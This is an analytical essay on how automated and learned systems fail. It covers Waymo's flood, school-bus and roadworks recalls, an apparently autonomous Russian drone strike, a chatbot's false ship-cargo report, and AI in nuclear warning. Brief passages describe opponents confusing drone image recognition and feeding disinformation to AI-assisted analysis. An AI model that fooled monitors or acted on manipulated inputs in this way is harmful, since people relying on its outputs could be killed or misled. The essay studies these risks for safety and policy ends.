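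Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He also argued that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also relies more on the cars' own decisions in unusual conditions.

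### What people can still do in time

People can notice things that a model was never trained on, which is a good reason to keep them involved. An attentive operator in Tempe could have braked without first deciding whether the woman was a pedestrian or a bicycle. But this ability helps only someone who is already watching and has a couple of seconds to respond, so it is of little use in the 0.7 seconds available at 45 mph.

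People can also refuse to act on a machine's advice, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did when he judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Refusal usually takes longer than noticing a hazard, because the person needs a reason to doubt the machine and the authority to overrule it. The missile crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the deaths, but waiting is dangerous when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

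Limits set in advance work however little time there is to act, because people choose them beforehand and a machine can enforce them. The standby order for Patriot launchers was a weaker limit because one misunderstood command could remove it. An automatic brake or a speed limit built into a car doesn't depend on anyone remembering which mode the car is in.

Such limits can also give people more time. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it lowered its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. For the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, this increases the time budget from 0.7 to about 2.9 seconds, just above the average takeover time in the simulator studies.

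## Robotaxi failures in floods, at school buses and in roadworks

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver to take over. It can send questions to remote staff, but otherwise its software has to handle whatever is on the road. Waymo must report crashes and safety defects to NHTSA and voluntarily publishes its mileage. Its fleet is therefore one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a long statistical record with detailed accounts of rare failures.

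### The crash record

The most detailed peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and counted them regardless of fault. They compared these with human crash rates, based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same places, road types and vehicle types.

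Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

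Waymo has since updated its figures, reporting that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes a correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes thought to go unreported, which raises it by almost half. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

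The figures imply about three serious-injury crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. A 95 per cent interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the difference. Deaths don't show a clear difference. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, and at least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. One was a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to *Data*, a 2026 article on Tucson.com.

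IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, supports the main result. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial contacts from the federal data and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, almost the same as in Waymo's own figures. The overall result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

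Both studies use mileage data from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need that data because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, and its results are consistent with theirs.

Critics mostly question what the averages mean. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Koopman's view that such figures can be used as public relations to play down edge cases. Others object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so automatic emergency braking might account for much of the improvement. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters less to a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its current traffic safer.

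### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

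The car had detected the hazard, so a better detector alone might not have helped. The defect was that, on faster roads, the software could slow a car for such water without stopping it. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but a car has to stop before a flood. Waymo has not explained publicly why the software didn't require a stop. Its engineers may have worried that cars would stop in fast traffic for harmless puddles, but this is a guess.

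In principle, a simple fallback rule could have prevented the accident by stopping the car whenever the water ahead might be impassable. The car would need about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph on a wet road, assuming it braked at 4 m/s². The recall report doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule would have worked at that speed.

Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to Fox Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The warnings were enough to foresee that some roads might be under water, without any understanding of the software.

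Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall didn't require returning cars to a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and can update it remotely. Waymo was still developing the final repair when it filed its report on 6 May, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the repair. The recall papers therefore document a restriction but give no evidence that the cars had learned to handle floods.

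### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A car came out of a side street, stopped beside a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off.

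Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changes how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. A car stops for a school bus. The new predictions sometimes lead the system to conclude that it is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
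4. The car moves off to get out of the way, although the bus still has its stop arm out.

The features that kept cars from blocking buses existed before the August release, but Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before. Its cars had already driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the company had not yet introduced the fault, so those miles couldn't reveal it.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault either, because Waymo knew of no collisions related to it. NHTSA opened its investigation after seeing a media report. Austin's school district, Austin ISD, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

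The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., about eight hours a day, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The recall report doesn't mention this pause. Waymo's remedy was a software update, which it installed on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of these cars may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain what happened in January.

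At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The school district had asked Waymo not to operate at that hour. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because the wrong answer came from a person, a repair to the prediction software could not have prevented it.

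Five other vehicles passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools have recorded thousands of such violations, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the November update had made its cars better than people at this task. These counts can't show whether this is true without the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

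NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair date. The repair therefore did not end the problem, but the finding does not show that violations became more frequent, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it.

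Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If this covers about 20 school weeks in Austin, the old rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about 30. By the rule of three, 20 weeks with no violations would put the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate, with 95 per cent confidence. But a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and a lower rate in 2026 would not show that the November 2025 repair caused the drop.

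### Closed freeway lanes

The third recall began with two different failures on freeways, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

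On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The April measures had addressed closures but did not prevent this. Waymo says its system gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car recognises a closed lane but treats it as the lesser danger, better recognition of cones won't keep it out.

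Construction zones were a known hazard. According to Asianet Newsable (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024 that included reports of cars entering construction zones, and closed it in July 2025 after earlier recalls. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so Waymo could have learned of them from a list of scheduled roadworks.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update is meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow the car when it may be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The recall report is dated 2 July, which is too soon to show whether the repair worked.

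None of these events had much effect on the crash record. San Antonio is not among the five cities in Waymo's comparison, which also excludes freeways, and the school-bus violations caused no collisions. If Waymo's cars had wrongly passed 100 buses and injured a child once, the company's total of injury crashes would have risen only from about 183 to 184. The cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle a particular situation badly.

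### Restrictions and repairs

Waymo could restrict its cars within a day, but repairing them took weeks.

| Failure | Vehicles recalled | First restriction on where cars could drive | Software repair on all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 3,791 | Same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
| School buses | 3,067 | None in the recall report | 56 days after the first known case |
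| Freeway lanes in the Bay Area | 3,871 | Next day | 42 days after the event |

A restriction is quicker than a repair because engineers only have to recognise where the failure might happen again, not find out why the software failed. It also gives a firm bound, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, even if its software still has the fault. A repair has to change the software's behaviour without causing a new fault, and the August release had caused one.

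But a restriction works only if engineers can identify the dangerous conditions in advance. Weather warnings and maps may miss a street that floods in a sudden downpour. School buses are even harder to avoid, because they stop on ordinary streets throughout a city. The restriction that Austin's schools wanted would have worked during their usual hours, but it would have kept Waymo's cars off the road during both rush hours. Waymo would have lost much of its business, and its passengers might have gone back to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

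The three recall reports put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent. In many recalls, a bad batch of parts affects only some of the cars, but these cars ran the same software. That helps explain why five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven did in the Bay Area on another. As in the San Francisco power cut, many copies of one system met the same unusual conditions at once. Shared software also means that one good repair can reach every car, whereas correcting one human driver does not correct the others.

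### What outsiders still don't know

Any experienced driver could have named floods, school buses and roadworks as hazards, so they don't belong to Koopman's long tail of strange events. But it was hard to predict how the system would fail. A safety engineer might have listed "fails to detect a school bus", for example, without thinking of a car that detects the bus, stops, and then drives off to get out of its way.

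Testers could have caught this without access to the software by staging a long stop by a school bus, with other vehicles waiting behind it, and repeating the test after each release. Waymo may have done something similar. The recall reports mention that the school-bus repair passed validation but don't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they included the conditions that caused the later violations.

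The reports also give almost no information about which components were learned. The field for the cause is blank in all three, and the descriptions of the defects never mention a neural network. Developers often use learned models to detect objects and predict how other road users will move, so such models may have failed to recognise the closure signs or misjudged what the buses would do. The priority given to freeway hazards could equally have come from a rule that an engineer wrote. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how often learned components caused the failures, although they are good evidence about how a complete driving system fails.

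## Weapons and nuclear warning

Waymo could keep its cars off flood-prone roads within a day, and the roads they drove the next day were much like those they had driven before. Armed forces rarely have either advantage. They cannot recall a missile by updating a map, and an enemy deliberately creates the situations that a weapon handles worst.

How much this matters depends on the job. Militaries can use a learned model for at least four kinds of work, with very different time limits.

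| Role | Time in which people can catch an error | What people can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to about a minute | Usually nothing once the interceptor hits |
| Target selection by a drone | None after launch, if the drone has no radio link | Nothing after the strike |
| Intelligence advice | Often hours or days | Officials can withdraw a report until somebody acts on it |
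| Nuclear warning and launch advice | Minutes, in the worst case | Officials can withdraw a warning, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile |

The times are rough estimates, and for nuclear warning they depend partly on policy. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders who launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, may have only minutes to decide. In other scenarios they could have days or weeks.

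### Defences that are too fast for people

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 2 kilometres in under seven seconds. Since about 1980 the US Navy has therefore fitted ships with Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at a missile without waiting for approval. Phalanx uses conventional software, but the same need for speed would apply to a learned model. The crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and its short range limits the area in which it can do harm.

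Human crews also mistake friendly aircraft for threats. In late December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18 jets for anti-ship missiles, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online. They shot one down and nearly hit the other. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. A learned classifier might do better than this crew, although the Patriot shootings show that automated classification can produce the same kind of error.

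Engineers can thoroughly test how often a classifier mistakes ordinary aircraft for missiles by having it watch air traffic without control of any weapon. If it had watched all of the roughly 41,000 coalition flights during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and never labelled an aircraft a missile, the rule of three would put its false-target rate below about one in 14,000 flights in similar conditions. Real attacks are much rarer, so engineers would have far less evidence about how often it misses one.

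### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target itself. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, as it got close, software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks selected one to hit.

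As evidence for their case, the investigators say that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also found small Nvidia computers inside Molniya drones that had struck the city. They say the data on the computer were not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the objects it had learned to attack.

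Nvidia has confirmed from photographs that the computers are its Jetson Orin model, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The hardware does not establish what the software did. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The code is better evidence of autonomous targeting, but the published descriptions of it come from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Autonomous targeting is therefore the most likely explanation, but it has not been independently confirmed for that drone.

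Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A person had already chosen to attack a petrol station, and the drone's software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly. The reported failure was a collision rather than a mistaken identification, so a test of the drone's object recognition would have given no warning of these deaths.

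*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths are the first Russia has caused without a human in the loop. They may not be the first in the war, since Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

Until recently, both armies' only large-scale use of machine vision was to keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator had already picked. This lets a person reject a bad target, but it needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Without the link, people have to set every limit before launch, such as where the drone may attack, how long it may search and what it may hit. The limit on where it may attack also depends on the drone's navigation working.

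### A chatbot's error about a ship

Intelligence officers usually have more time, but they may not use it to check a model's work. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

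According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

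CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board. Neither the Pentagon nor the command responsible answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

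If the account is right, the human check worked, though only just in time. A note in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have made the check easier. A year earlier, Shanahan had recommended that US leaders require similar disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment used in planning nuclear options, because decision-makers may otherwise not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

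### No nuclear war to learn from

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* that people should expect a learned system to fail in a nuclear crisis. A model needs examples, and a warning model would have none of the event it is meant to recognise, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, when propeller-driven aircraft carried them. Even self-driving cars, which have abundant data, still make fatal mistakes.

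Scharre is especially worried about a model that works well in peacetime. Officers would be encouraged to trust it by its record, and it might then fail in the first real crisis, when they had the least time to notice. This risk combines automation bias with the limits on applying test results to untested conditions.

Engineers have data for part of the warning task because countries launch hundreds of rockets a year. They can use these launches to train and test a model that detects a launch from its heat and estimates where the rocket is going. They can also count false alarms, but ten years without one would only put the rate below 0.3 a year with 95 per cent confidence, and that limit might not hold in a war because the data would come from peacetime.

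The missing data are about how to interpret a launch during a crisis, when an opponent may move forces, jam sensors and fire conventional missiles all at once. Scharre also says that AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty. This may be too sweeping, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because even if a model could cope with a nuclear crisis, nobody could establish that beforehand.

### Petrov's judgement

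On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than a month earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

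Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. He later said he had never been certain and put the odds of a real attack at about even.

An example with invented numbers shows how such reasoning works. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in a quiet year is one in 1,000. An alarm is then about 100 times more likely to be false than real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in the coming week might be one in 50, while the chance of a false alarm that week is still about one in 520. The probability that an alarm is real becomes

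0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0019) ≈ 91 per cent

Suppose the alarm shows only five missiles. If one in 100 real attacks would start with that few, but half of all false alarms show that few, the probability of a real attack falls to about 17 per cent.

The sensors are equally accurate throughout this example. The answer changes because the estimate of the enemy's intentions changes, and no log of past sensor readings contains that estimate. A programmer could write a rule that flags warnings of small attacks as suspect, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with a small attack. Petrov could use reasons that nobody had listed in advance.

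It is uncertain how much depended on him, because his job was to report an attack, not to order a response, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. His case is also a poor guide to how often people get such decisions right. Another officer might have passed the false alarm on, much as the Patriot crew acted on theirs.

### Opponents who choose the inputs

Ukrainian defenders are already looking for weaknesses in Russian drones' software. According to Tom's Hardware, they prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia to confuse the drones' image recognition.

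Shanahan expects similar attempts against nuclear decision-making. An opponent could fabricate video of a leader making a threat, or produce disinformation to affect the indicators that analysts watch for signs of an attack. The opponent wouldn't need access to the warning system if the system used public information, as the analyst's chatbot did in the case of the Chinese ship.

Opposing systems can also react to each other. Suppose one country's software recommends raising its alert level by 0.8 steps for every step the other side takes, and the other side's software recommends 1.5 steps in return. Each exchange multiplies the alert level by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and after ten exchanges it is about six times as high. If the other side's software recommended 1.2 steps instead, the product would be 0.96 and the alert level would slowly fall. Neither country can tell whether the level will rise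 or fall by testing its own software, because the result also depends on the other side's secret settings.

Scharre called the possible result a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the flash crash. Two hostile countries have no equivalent of the automatic trading halt that stopped the fall in futures prices during that crash.

Software can make a crisis more dangerous even if it works. Shanahan describes a country that uses AI to reliably locate an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The opponent might then doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike and feel pressure to use them early.

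### The case for using AI in nuclear warning

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued against Scharre in the debate, thinks AI could give leaders more time to decide. While a missile is in flight, every minute staff spend working out what is happening leaves one less minute for the decision. She wants computers to find patterns and calculate flight paths while people make the judgement. She and Scharre agreed that people should keep the final decision.

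The time saved depends on how much checking the model's answer needs. A model that cuts the analysis from eight minutes to three gives the president five more minutes, unless staff spend those five minutes confirming its answer. If they skip the confirmation, the president has more time to think about information that may be wrong. Mineiro's argument is therefore strongest for calculations that people can verify quickly, such as where a missile on a known path will land.

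*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, finds that AI could lower nuclear risk as well as raise it. Shanahan lists several possible benefits, including better early warning, more consistent tracking of an opponent's forces, better verification of arms-control agreements and safer warheads. Verification and warhead design seem the easiest to accept, because experts have time to review the results. Shanahan still expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launch.

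Some analysts think automated launch is unlikely because no leader would want to give up that power. History offers some support for this view. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after a first strike, but built one that left the last step to officers in a bunker. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision-making.

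A leader might delegate the launch decision to an automated system to make a nuclear threat more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of parliament and members of the public with an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Their results suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system can be more credible than one that leaves people in control. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) write that states at a strategic disadvantage may accept more risk from AI in exchange for speed. A leader who never delegates can still launch by mistake after a false warning.

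### Rules on human control

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was last issued in January 2023 and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems from this review if they defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

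The directive calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. It also requires a weapon to keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask an operator if it cannot. These bounds are useful because engineers can enforce some of them without understanding the model. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, and a senior official can waive the review in an urgent case.

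Pentagon policy has since emphasized speed more. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" military, which Schuler says extends from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. CNN's sources said the US government had no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the AI company Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the military use them to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'* reports that President Trump told federal agencies in late February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that month that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully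 autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in future.

Amodei's objection is about reliability, so evidence could in principle settle it, but only for a particular weapon in stated conditions. A supplier can restrict only its own models, and Engadget reports that the Pentagon has since made deals with several other technology companies.

Commitments on nuclear weapons are more specific about who decides. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022 by promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That wording also covers the analysis given to a leader, although Shanahan notes that the 2022 document doesn't mention AI. An early draft of a US declaration on military AI contained similar language, but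 the final version did not.

American law and military policy both support keeping people involved in nuclear decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) cites a policy statement in the US defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a launch order. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up decisions but that a human would stay in the loop. None of these commitments specifies how much time that person needs or what independent information they must have.

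### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan think that promises of human control create a false sense of security. They propose that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year, and let each state decide how to meet it. The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

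Reactor engineers estimate such rates with event trees, which trace how an initial fault could lead to an accident and assign a probability to each step. Saltini and Pan sketch one for a warning model that reports a nonexistent threat. Automatic checks might correct the data. If they don't, operators might compare the report with the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false threat becomes the basis for a recommended strike.

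Suppose the model reports such a threat once every ten years, the automatic checks miss one in 1,000, and the operators miss one in 1,000 of those. The yearly probability that a false threat gets past both is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million

This only just meets the proposed limit, without counting other ways an accidental launch could start. If operators tend to trust a report that has passed the automatic checks, they might instead miss one in ten, which would raise the result to one in 100,000, or 100 times the limit.

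The operators' figure is the hardest to establish. Reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves from many plants, but nobody has a record of how officers respond to convincing false warnings in a nuclear crisis. Drills help only if people behave in them as they would in a real crisis. By the rule of three, testing the whole system directly would take 30 million years without a failure.

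Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods deal poorly with human and organisational factors, so they would keep several layers of safeguards. They also accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or may decide that even one in 10 million is too high. An event tree would still let a state compare two designs and remove a use of AI that clearly adds risk. An international limit based on one would be much harder to enforce, because a state could prove that it complied only by revealing how its nuclear command system works.
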